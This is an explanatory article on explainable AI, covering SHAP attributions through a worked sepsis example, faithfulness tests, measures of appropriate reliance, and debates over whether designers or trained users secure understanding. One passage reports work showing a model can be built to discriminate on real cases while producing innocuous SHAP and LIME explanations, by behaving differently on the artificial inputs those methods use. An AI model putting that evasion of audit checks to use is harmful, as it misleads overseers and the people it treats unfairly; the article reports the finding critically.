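# Explainable AI: what design can secure and what users must be able to do

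## What an AI explanation is and what its reader must do with it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that aims to let people understand why an AI system produced a particular output. The output might be a warning that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a ranking of job applicants, or a risk score for a family reported to child-protection services. In most such settings, a person sees the output and makes the final decision. That person is the system's user, and the patient, applicant or family is the affected person. An explanation is information that either of them receives about why the system produced its output.

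Researchers disagree about what makes understanding possible. On the design view, the people who build the system are responsible for securing it. On the competence view, only people with certain knowledge, skills and habits of judgement can use explanations responsibly, however good the design. Both views rest on assumptions about what an explanation contains and what a reader can properly conclude from it.

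### Opaque models and the ways of explaining them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that developers fit to past cases. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow directly. A scoring rule for stroke risk might add one point for high blood pressure and another for age over 75, and a doctor can check the total by hand. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable, and usually include short decision trees and linear regressions in this group.

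A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, using millions or more fitted numbers, hardly any of which stand for something a doctor would recognise. An engineer can inspect every one of them and still not know why a particular patient scored high. Such a model is called opaque, or a "black box". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, attribute this opacity partly to the models' capacity to combine dozens or hundreds of factors, which is also what makes them attractive. They add that a simpler model is not always less accurate: a stroke model by Letham and colleagues matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score. Readability also depends on the user. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, observe that even a decision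 tree can be too hard to follow for a user who faces many variables and lacks the mathematics.

Developers can add a post hoc explanation to an opaque model by running a further calculation on the finished model and presenting the result in a form a person can read. The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which assigns each input (such as an age, a laboratory value or a word) a share of the output.

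For images, an attribution is a heat map that colours the areas that weighed most. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so the reader has to interpret the map, even though it looks as if it needs no interpretation. In Cinà and colleagues' example, colour over a kidney does not establish that the model responded to the kidney rather than something else in the same place. They consider attributions over health records safer, since a glucose value means something on its own. Heat maps have been more useful for finding faults. *Explainable AI in medicine* (Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes, 2025) cites work that used heat maps to expose models that relied on stray artefacts in the data, a failure known as shortcut learning.

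A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the result. For example, the bank's system would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 3,000 euros more. There are usually many such changes, and somebody has to choose which one the applicant sees. An explanation by similar cases shows earlier patients whom the model treats like the current one, and the reader must judge whether the similarity matters. Written explanations give reasons in sentences, which a language model may now write. They are the easiest kind to read and perhaps the easiest to believe. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people who receive long written explanations tend to accept plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

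### Reading a sepsis alert

Take a hospital system that estimates the risk of sepsis and displays a feature attribution beside the estimate. The numbers here are invented.

| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.10 |
| Age | +0.08 |
| Lactate | +0.12 |
| Blood pressure | −0.05 |
| Output | 0.25 |

The contributions sum to the output minus the baseline, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), calls completeness. A reader may infer from the table that the model puts this patient 0.15 above the baseline, that the patient's lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) has the largest upward share, and that blood pressure pulled the estimate down. These inferences are all about the model's arithmetic. Published systems produce displays of the same form. In *Machine Learning-Augmented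 Triage for Sepsis*, for example, a patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.84 had a contribution of +0.31 from the ratio of two blood proteins, and a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L was among the other upward contributions.

What does not follow is easier to see once one knows where a figure like 0.12 comes from. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the proceeds are the 0.15. The method first needs a value v(S), the model's output when it "has" only the inputs in a set S. A common way to get it is to keep the patient's own values for the inputs in S, fill in the rest from a group of reference patients, and average the outputs. The share of input i is then

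φᵢ = the average, over all orders in which the inputs could join, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

where S holds the inputs that joined before i.

Suppose adding age alone raises the output from 0.10 to 0.14 and adding lactate alone raises it to 0.18, but adding both raises it to 0.30 because the model gives high lactate more weight in older patients. Blood pressure lowers the output by 0.05 in every combination. Lactate adds 0.08 when it is added before age and 0.16 when it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so lactate's average contribution is 0.12.

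So 0.12 lies between two effects and equals neither. Replacing this patient's lactate with the reference patients' values, and changing nothing else, would lower the model's output by 0.16 on average, to 0.09. A reader who expected it to fall by 0.12 would have misread the display, even before considering any medical question.

It follows even less that lactate causes the risk, or that lowering it with a drug would make the patient safer. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) shows that in general a Shapley value bears no relationship to causality. *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis* works through the case of an intensive-care patient with pulmonary fibrosis, for whom the model's output was 0.002 against a baseline of 0.6211. The absence of antibiotics was among the factors that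 lowered the output. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect infection, so their absence presumably means that no one suspected an infection. A reader who knows how wards work will not conclude that withholding antibiotics prevents sepsis. Mistaking an attribution for a cause is much easier with an unfamiliar laboratory ratio, and Sarpong and Commey have found causal readings of attributions in published research.

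The display also doesn't show that 0.25 is a good estimate. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues retell a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had more often sent patients with lung disease straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. But hospitals that used the model to decide whom to admit would have turned away especially vulnerable people. An accurate attribution for one of these patients would have put a minus sign beside asthma, and the reader would have needed to know something about pneumonia and about the treatment behind the records to see the danger. Checking whether a system's outputs are right requires validation, which means testing its accuracy and safety on cases like those in which people will use it. Even validation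 needs care here, because the asthma prediction would have looked accurate on past records from the same hospitals.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

The attributions so far have described the model correctly, but some attributions do not. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would expect. A heat map that highlights the tumour is plausible, but it may be unfaithful if the model relied on something at the edge of the scan.

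Inspecting a map cannot show whether it faithfully reflects how the model works, so researchers test this by changing the inputs or the model. One test removes the inputs to which the map gives the largest shares and measures how far the output falls. The removal can leave the model with data unlike anything it was trained on, which makes the fall hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the numbers a model had learned in training with random ones, which should change a faithful map a great deal. Sarpong and Commey report that two established methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check.

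Methods that pass such tests may still disagree. In a study cited by the same survey, Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to the same predictions and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between the results (1 would mean identical rankings). Sarpong and Commey find much of this disagreement unsurprising because the methods are designed to answer different questions. One compares the patient with an average patient, another with an input of all zeros, and for one widely used method, changing this baseline alone can reverse the sign of most contributions. In the sepsis example, someone had to decide whether the baseline of 0.10 described all patients on the ward or only those in intensive care, and the +0.12 has no definite meaning unless the reader knows which they chose.

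Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can also deceive users deliberately, by building a model that discriminates on real cases but yields innocuous explanations. This works because SHAP and a related method, LIME, query the model with artificial inputs, and the model does not discriminate on those.

No nurse or recruiter can run these checks during a working day. This supports the design view, just as the asthma case supports the competence view.

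### Appropriate reliance, in numbers

A user consults an explanation to make a better decision. The standard for this is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites a stricter definition by Schemmer and colleagues, which requires the user to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, or automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

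Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. A user decides all 100 cases without explanations, then decides 100 comparable cases with them.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 82 |
| Advice accepted in total | 88 | 96 |

The number of correct decisions is the sum of the top two rows, as in the formulas in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). The explanation led the user to make three more correct acceptances and five fewer correct rejections. She therefore agreed with the system eight more times but made two fewer correct decisions. She still did better than the system would have done alone, with a score of 80, but her margin over it halved.

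Agreement is a poor measure of decision quality, but a vendor who measured only agreement would count this as a success. With 88 acceptances, the user could have decided anywhere from 68 to 92 cases correctly, depending on which twelve pieces of advice she rejected. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a starker example, in which a system is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7%, so their accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. More agreement also lowers the best score our user could reach, from 92 at 88 acceptances to 84 at 96.

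Counting correct decisions can also mislead. If a system is right more than half the time, anything that makes people accept its advice more often across the board will improve their results, whether or not they understand it. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) came close to this. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often as before (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance). Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the two comparisons, a real but modest gain, and the paper warns against treating it as evidence that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring the loss from following advice too often or too rarely separately from the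 loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

Some of the 76 correct acceptances may be cases the user would have decided the same way without the system. To filter these out, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the case and the advice together, because many workplaces don't allow an independent first decision and because people may stick to their first guess.

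### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the argument between the design view and the competence view comes from treating separate questions about meaning, effects and responsibility as one question.

Usage is unsettled on whether "explainable" describes a system by itself or only in relation to readers with certain abilities. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite a 2020 review of 85 papers that found no agreement on what an explanation is, and a later review that found definitions varying with the setting and the recipient. Even technical writers refer to the reader in their definitions. Sarpong and Commey call interpretability a property of a model, but define it as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure. Räz and colleagues require an explanation to give accurate and relevant information about how the output arose, in a form that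 its recipient can grasp. They concede that these requirements are in tension, since a fuller account is usually harder to understand.

Grasping also takes more than one form. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "knowing that" from "knowing how", each of which can be shallow or deep. A data scientist who can derive the Shapley value may have no idea what to do about a high lactate. An experienced nurse may know exactly when to distrust the alert but be unable to say what the +0.12 stands for. Competence theorists build on "knowing how" when they treat understanding as a set of abilities. An explanation can also make readers think they have understood when they have gained neither kind of knowledge.

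What makes explanations work in practice is an empirical question that no definition can settle. Cinà and colleagues accept that users misread explanations and are swayed by those that confirm their existing beliefs. They reply that many researchers also misuse p-values, which they think is not a good argument for abandoning significance testing. Their main remedy is training, along with better interfaces. The comparison shows at most that misuse alone is no reason to give up a tool. It does not show that training works, and trained researchers have misused p-values for long enough to cast doubt on it. We can learn whether a course, a redesigned display or neither moves a user from 82 back to 84 only through experiments that count right and wrong acceptances separately.

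A third question is who is responsible when an explanation fails. In the example above, the user accepted 17 pieces of wrong advice with the explanation and 12 without it. The user who trusted the display, the maker who designed it, and the hospital that bought it and perhaps gave her an afternoon's training all played a part in the five additional errors. Institutions often make a person the last defence against the system's mistakes, and she then bears formal responsibility for the decision. Whether she should is a moral and legal question, and answering the other two questions does not settle it. Similarly, a road sign's legibility depends on what drivers can see, and drivers have to pass an eye test, but the highway authority is still responsible for the size of the letters.

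## The case that explainability is the designer's job

In the sepsis example, a nurse could wrongly read the +0.12 beside a patient's lactate as the amount the estimate would fall if the lactate were typical. The hospital could teach all its nurses how Shapley values work. If the maker instead changed the display to read "with a typical lactate: 0.09", neither current nurses nor new ones would need that training.

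The design view generalises from cases like this. Designers control what appears on the screen, and one correction reaches every user, whereas a training course reaches only the people who attend, and they may forget it. The argument assumes this forgetting, which experiments on training can test. If the intended readers regularly misread an explanation, the product is defective, just as an infusion pump is defective if nurses regularly misread its dose display. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) treat explanation as a design process in which developers ask who needs the explanation, what that person needs explained and how to deliver it.

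### Choosing a model that people can read

The most radical design remedy is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should do this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs and a secret formula. Rudin reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict equally well.

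Many researchers believe that interpretability costs accuracy. Rudin considers this a myth when the data consist of meaningful, structured variables, such as age or number of arrests. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but the team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results, correcting the data and refitting the models. The team's most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few variables.

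Rudin also argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the opaque model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can arrive at them by a different calculation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

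This argument works best against explanations that are themselves models, which is how Rudin defines "explanation". It does not apply to counterfactual explanations. The statement that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 3,000 euros more can be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again with the higher income. But such a statement leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

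Readable models also prevent some ordinary mistakes. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. A model made of three rules would let them see the omission at once. Models that need fewer entries also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With two entries, the chance is 2%.

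Rudin concedes that companies may find it hard to profit from a simple formula, and she sees policy as the only way round this. She also accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images, although she expects that developers can build some interpretability into those models too. She declines to give a general definition of interpretability because it depends on the domain. Usually, she writes, an interpretable model has a form that makes it useful to someone, or that respects what people know about the domain. This description doesn't specify who must find the model useful. Even a readable version of the pneumonia model would have needed a reader who could see that the way it handled asthma was dangerous.

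### Asking users what they need

Where the model stays opaque, designers have to choose among explanations, and the obvious way to choose is to ask users. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, did this indirectly, by interviewing 20 design practitioners at IBM about the users of their products. They treated every explanation as the answer to a question and prepared nine kinds of question that designers could expect, including why the system gave this result, why it did not give another, what would happen if an input changed, and what data the system had learned from. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine kinds.

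The interviews also showed that the right explanation depends on what the user will do next. A planner who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know why, because she can do nothing about bad weather but may be able to solve a smaller problem with a quick phone call. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors disliked being told how the system had reached its recommendation, so the team had it present published studies that matched the patient, much as a doctor would look for evidence. Liao and colleagues also favour explanations that users can query further, since one answer often prompts another question.

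In 2019, Jin, Fan and colleagues recruited 32 adults without technical knowledge of AI for the study reported in *Invisible Users* (2023). The study used four tasks: estimating the price of one's house, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. After a five-minute tutorial, participants chose and ranked cards that showed different forms of explanation, for purposes such as detecting bias or learning from the system.

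Participants favoured feature attribution, choosing it at least half the time for eight of the eleven purposes. But they tended to assume that the features were independent and that they caused the outcome. The lactate figure encourages the same two mistakes. Participants had trouble with other forms of explanation too. Only seven clearly understood that a "typical example" represents a whole class, and others confused it with a case similar to their own. Seven found decision trees difficult, which complicates Rudin's remedy because short trees are a standard interpretable model. The researchers had checked that everyone understood the cards before the ranking began.

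People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to what they understand, and a designer who built what these participants chose would have shipped a display that they misread. The study also did not have them make decisions with the explanations. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) describe another problem with asking people what they want. People tend to say yes when offered an explanation because the drawbacks don't come to mind, a habit that researchers call the "why-not mentality".

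In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock system and asked what they would do with each part of it. The system advised the doctors on drug doses and the teachers on placing students in computer science courses. The study produced a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions, such as opening a patient's record or calling a pharmacist. A designer can use it to state in advance what a piece of information should lead users to do, and then test whether they do it. The actions also include changes of belief. One doctor, for example, said that seeing which variables the model used would increase trust in it, but a designer should not count increased trust as a success in itself.

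### Watching clinicians at work

A Norwegian development team found that asking can yield little. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the team for 18 months as it turned a trained model into a tool for a hospital clinic (*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, 2026). The model uses a three-minute video to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting movement disorder caused by early brain damage. Specialists usually can't diagnose it confidently until a child is between one and two years old, but treatment is more effective if it starts earlier.

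The researchers spent 73 hours observing clinicians, interviewed the developers eight times and sat in on ten of their meetings. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants. To limit any effect on the infants' care, the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

The developers had already tried technical explanations, which did not satisfy the clinicians. They then asked the clinicians what they would need to trust the system, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The clinicians had no questions about the first infant, because they agreed with the system's estimate of a 1% risk. The system also estimated a 1% risk for the second infant, but a specialist whom Sporsem and colleagues call Hanne was slightly worried and had planned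 another examination. She asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

The team then spent three days watching how the clinicians reached their own conclusions. Once, three of them disagreed about an infant. The one who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed ten seconds of video three times, pointing and hardly speaking, until the others saw them too. The developers built their explanation around this habit. They drew a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could go straight to the suspicious seconds. For the third infant, the overall estimate was 8%, and the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and found a clenched fist, which they said was usually a coincidence if there were no other signs.

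Hanne later said that she would be accountable for the final decision, and that the graph let her judge each prediction using her own expertise. One clinician called this expertise a "gut feeling" from observing the child. An explanation of the network's internals would have given clinicians little to compare with that feeling. The developers had expected users to want such an explanation because they themselves felt responsible for the model's correctness and wanted to know which patterns it had found. Sporsem and colleagues propose the term "evaluative requirements" for features that help users test a prediction against their own assessment. They draw on Tim Miller's idea that systems should supply evidence for and against several possibilities instead of defending one recommendation.

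The case is good evidence for the design view because a redesign succeeded where technical explanations had failed, without teaching the clinicians machine learning. It is weaker evidence that anyone understood the model. The graph shows when the estimate rises but not why. The clinicians themselves offered the clenched fist as an explanation, and nothing on the screen showed that the model had responded to it. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the system and then give its predictions too much weight.

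The system estimated a 76% risk for the eighth infant, whose risk the clinicians considered low. Hanne first thought, "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and carried out a standard movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but wanted to monitor the infant more closely. The system may have prompted a useful second look, or the clinicians may have been starting to rely on it too much. The study does not report whether the child developed the condition, and nine infants would have been too few to show whether the graph improves decisions. It does document that the clinicians came to trust the system. Two of the study's co-authors were also informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the hospital and university commercialise the system.

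### Why responsibility presupposes reasons

Hanne wanted something to compare with her own judgement because she would have to answer for the decision. Some philosophers argue more generally that a person often needs access to an AI system's reasons to be responsible for a decision it supports.

Proponents of this view start from the claim that somebody should be answerable when a decision wrongs someone. The prospect of blame makes decision-makers careful, and the wronged person can fairly demand an apology or amends. If a system decides alone, there may be nobody to blame, since its developers and buyers often could not have foreseen the particular output. They conclude that a human should usually make the final decision.

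However, putting a human in the process is not enough to make someone responsible for the outcome. We don't blame someone who flips a light switch and, because of a freak wiring fault, electrocutes a neighbour, since she could not have known she was doing that. Similarly, suppose a recruiter follows an accredited system and rejects a Black woman whom the system marked down for her race and gender. The recruiter knows that she is rejecting an applicant, but without access to the system's reasons she cannot know that she is discriminating, so she isn't responsible for the discrimination.

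The recruiter is in a worse position when she disagrees with the system. She may rank an applicant among the best three when the system does not. The system could be biased, or its ranking could reflect evidence that people with this applicant's otherwise excellent record soon leave for better jobs. If she can't tell which, her choice is arbitrary whether or not she follows the system. If she and the system agree, its advice doesn't change her decision. A system that gives no reasons is therefore either pointless or a threat to the responsibility that the human was there to bear. An employer who demands diligence from the recruiter has to give her reasons she can assess, and only the system's makers can provide them.

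The step about disagreement doesn't fully hold, because the recruiter may not need the system's reasons. If she knew how often the system had been right in past disagreements, she would have a sound basis for following or overruling it. She still wouldn't know whether she was discriminating in this case, so the argument holds for wrongs of that kind.

Users must also be able to interpret the reasons a system gives them. A biased system may rely on an applicant's university, hobbies and postcode without ever mentioning race. The recruiter then has to recognise that the university is historically Black, and the argument's proponents accept that this takes background knowledge and an awareness that models can discriminate. They also accept that developers may have to approximate an opaque model's reasons with a simpler model, and Rudin's objection about faithfulness applies to those approximations.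 The argument does establish that nobody can fairly blame a user for overlooking reasons the system never gave her, if she had no other way of knowing them.

### Writing the reader into the specification

If makers owe users reasons they can use, someone has to turn that duty into requirements that engineers can build to and testers can check. Software engineers usually treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, like speed or security, which governs how a system must work rather than what tasks it performs. Users' needs for explanation are hard to pin down, however. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) describes them as highly subjective, because they vary with the context and with a person's experience of the system, and gives engineers the job of translating them into formal requirements.

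According to Obaidi and colleagues, such a requirement has to state who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form and detail, and how to verify that the system provides it. An invented example for the sepsis display is that nine out of ten ward nurses, after looking at the alert for 15 seconds, can state what the estimate would be with a typical lactate level. A requirement can also call for a change to the system that removes the need for an explanation. They drew up ten properties of a well-written requirement and built a tool, supported by a language model, that helps engineers apply them. Six requirements engineers worked 23.5% faster with the tool, and 18 developers found no significant difference in quality between its requirements and manually written ones. The evaluation covered only the writing of requirements, so it can't show whether users would understand the resulting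 explanations.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, a paper from August, put the reader into the definition itself. They define an explanation as

information I that contributes to R's understanding of X, in a context C and with a goal θ,

where X is the thing to be explained and R is a representative of a target group G. Each group has its own background knowledge and capacity to process information. The paper's running example is a smart coffee machine, whose target groups could be consumers, maintenance workers and software developers. A consumer whose order failed may only need to hear that the machine was cleaning itself.

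Leue and colleagues say that someone understands something if and only if they have one or several "understanding-related abilities". The notion comes from Speith and colleagues, for whom these abilities range from recognising content to designing it. Leue and colleagues then set requirements for explanations, including correctness and goodness. An explanation is correct if the system can derive it from provably correct models of itself and its context. It is good if it is correct and also measurably helps any representative of the group to understand. By the end of the paper, correctness and measurable help are part of the definition of an explanation, so a display that its intended nurses misread would not count as one.

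This makes the idea of a defective explanation precise, but the conditions need work. Since one ability is enough for understanding, a nurse who merely recognises that +0.12 belongs to lactate might qualify. A useful specification would have to name the ability required, such as predicting how the estimate would change or spotting wrong advice. Correctness may be too demanding a condition. Engineers can perhaps prove that a model of a coffee machine's cleaning cycle is correct, but it is unclear what would count as proof for the patterns a neural network finds in an infant's movements. Leue and colleagues admit that complete correctness is a problem for models of the context. They illustrated their requirements with two traffic scenarios and did not test them on people.

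### What the designer has to assume

One objection to including a target group in the definition of explainability is that designers can fit an explanation to readers only by assuming what those readers can already do. The specification then has to list the competences that good design was supposed to make unnecessary.

Defenders of the design view can accept this without giving up much of their position. Every product assumes something about its users, but a maker who tests how nurses read numbers and builds the display accordingly has not asked them to learn anything new. On this reading, the design view holds that makers should adapt products to users rather than expect users to adapt.

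The reply works only if the maker can't choose the readers. If half the nurses fail the lactate test, the maker can redesign the display or redefine the target group as "nurses who have completed the vendor's course". Redefining the group takes one line, and the same display may then meet its specification. Leue and colleagues' demand that an explanation help any representative of the group becomes easier to satisfy as the group gets smaller. The group therefore has to consist of the people who will be on shift, and it is probably better if someone other than the maker defines it.

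The objection is harder to answer where no display can replace the ability in question. The five-second graph is useful to people who can see that an infant's movements are abnormal, a skill clinicians acquire through special training and many years of practice. Sporsem and colleagues leave open what novices would need. In Norway, the skill is found mainly in the largest hospitals, and parents often travel long distances to reach it, which is one reason for building the system. So the explanation that worked suits the clinicians who need the system least. A family doctor in a small town could follow the graph to the last 30 seconds of a video and still not know what to look for. The maker could restrict the system to specialists, give her the estimate with evidence of its accuracy but no explanation, or add labelled examples of abnormal movements. Only the labelled examples would help her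 judge the prediction for herself, by teaching her to recognise such movements.

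## The case that users need competences of their own

The family doctor who does not know what to look for in the infant's video lacks a skill, and a better display can at most help her acquire it. On the competence view, most users of AI are in a similar position. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, argue this for medicine, especially for radiologists who use AI to read scans. They accept that makers should build accurate, fair and explainable systems, but they complain that writers on AI ethics have studied the system and neglected its operator, although even the best-designed technology fails when its operator is unskilled.

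### Responsibility before anything goes wrong

When people ask who is responsible for an AI system's mistake, they usually want to know who is liable or to blame. Sand and colleagues call this backward-looking responsibility, because the question arises only after someone has been harmed. Forward-looking responsibility covers what people must do to prevent the harm. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed may have to answer for it afterwards, but she also had a forward-looking responsibility to learn which tumours the software cannot detect.

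Sand and colleagues see these precautions as a safeguard for when a doctor can neither confirm nor refute the system's output. They suggest that if a system is more accurate and its users take such precautions, this might outweigh the remaining worries about its opacity. Users' competence would then partly replace an explanation of the system's output.

Medical training already has a tool for setting duties of this kind. An entrustable professional activity is a task that a trainee may perform unsupervised once she has shown, usually on several occasions, that she can do it. She starts by watching, then works under progressively looser supervision, and eventually supervises others. Radiologists have a published list of ten such activities, including interpreting examinations and obtaining informed consent. The list does not mention technical competence, so Sand and colleagues propose six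 additions.

A radiologist should know what range of outputs is reasonable for a given input. A deliberately exaggerated example of an unreasonable output is a system suggesting prostate cancer on the basis of a brain scan. Real errors are seldom so obvious, and to recognise them she has to know what kind of data the system uses, where the data came from and how their quality affects the result. She also has to remember that software that finds one kind of cancer will typically overlook another, so the absence of a warning does not mean that the patient is healthy.

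Some of the duties arise because both radiologists' skills and the software's accuracy can change over time. Studies of mammography found that radiologists become more accurate with training and experience, and they will get less of both if software takes over routine reading. Sand and colleagues want radiologists to be aware that their skills can decline in this way and to keep practising even when the software is accurate. For the same reason, they reject a proposal by Jha and Topol to turn radiologists into "information specialists" who no longer learn to interpret scans and so could not supervise software that does. Radiologists should also watch for falling accuracy in the software, since an update can make it worse and an intruder can tamper with it without leaving a physical trace.

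Finally, radiologists have a duty to their patients. If nobody can explain why the software flagged a piece of tissue, the radiologist should tell the patient how accurate the system was in tests and how far those results apply in an ordinary clinic.

Hardly any of this involves reading an explanation, and the duty to report accuracy applies even when there is none. The paper therefore makes a better case that users of AI need competence than that users of explanations do. Both kinds of user must judge what is reasonable. In the pneumonia case, a competent reader could have objected to the minus sign beside asthma as well as to the low estimate.

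### Abilities, skills and habits of mind

Some philosophical accounts of understanding treat competences like these as part of understanding itself. The most practical is the abilities account, which Leue and colleagues borrowed for their definition of an explanation. Its proponents say that a useful notion of understanding in this field should make sense to all the disciplines involved, cover different people's needs, allow understanding to be measured, and show how understanding contributes to aims such as fairness. They argue that abilities meet all four criteria, and they group these abilities into six clusters, illustrated here with the sepsis alert.

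| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing that 0.25 is an estimated risk and that +0.12 belongs to lactate |
| Assessing | Noticing that the estimate is unreasonable for this patient |
| Predicting | Estimating the output for a patient with a typical lactate |
| Intervening | Changing the model so that missing antibiotics no longer lower the estimate |
| Explaining | Telling a colleague which measurements raised the estimate and how they interacted |
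| Designing | Specifying the parts of a working system and how they fit together |

The abilities lower in the table are usually harder to acquire, but a person can have one without having all the earlier ones. A data scientist may be able to explain the calculation in full but lack the medical knowledge to assess the estimate. Few people need all six abilities. A nurse mostly needs to assess, while a developer who repairs a biased model needs to intervene.

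One advantage of abilities is that researchers can test them, for instance by asking a nurse to predict the system's output for ten new patients. Asking her whether she understands the system is no substitute, because people overestimate their own understanding, as psychologists found when they had people explain how everyday objects work. Critics object that someone might repeat an explanation without grasping it, or guess the right output. Proponents respond that researchers should test more carefully, by asking people to rephrase the explanation or predict outputs across a range of cases.

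However, on the abilities account, it doesn't matter where an ability comes from. The redesigned display shows every nurse the estimate for a typical lactate, 0.09, which even a nurse who has studied Shapley values cannot work out from the old display. Design can therefore do more than teaching to help nurses make this prediction. But assessment can depend on information that is missing from the records. A seizure can temporarily raise lactate, and if nobody has recorded the patient's seizure, no display can warn the nurse that it may explain his result.

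Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that practical understanding requires more than ability. His subject is AI in science, but one of his examples comes from medicine. Anyone with normal eyesight can see an X-ray, but they don't deserve credit for seeing it or understand the image as a result. An expert who finds the tumour has learned to scan, classify and judge, has some control over how she does it, and could teach it to others. Stuart calls such learned, controllable abilities skills. On his account, a person has practical understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully towards her goals, and is responsible for having gained those skills, in the sense that she deserves credit for the effort.

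If Stuart is right, a maker cannot supply understanding with the product. A nurse who reads 0.09 off the screen has achieved very little. Stuart allows that people may understand easy things, such as an unfamiliar traffic sign, without effort, but he treats this as a deviant kind of understanding that earns no praise. His account supports the competence view more firmly than the abilities account does, though partly because of how he defines understanding. Whether the nurse deserves credit makes no difference to the patient. If a display enabled untrained nurses to catch wrong advice as reliably as a course did, a hospital would have no clinical reason to prefer the course. Robustness is the part of Stuart's definition that matters on a ward. A skilled reader can cope when the hospital changes supplier or she moves to another unit, but someone who is only used to one display may not.

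A skilled person may also fail to use her skill. Stuart, following the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, uses this point to distinguish skills from virtues. A cook who never cooks at home can still be a good cook, but a person who always decides against helping others is not charitable. By the same reasoning, a nurse who could spot wrong advice but clicks through every alert has the skill but lacks a virtue. *AI Virtue* (2026) describes epistemic virtues as the values we endorse when we call people good knowers. Duncan Pritchard's examples include humility, conscientiousness and tenacity. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports his argument that these virtues require motivation, effort and reflection, so people cannot offload them onto technology.

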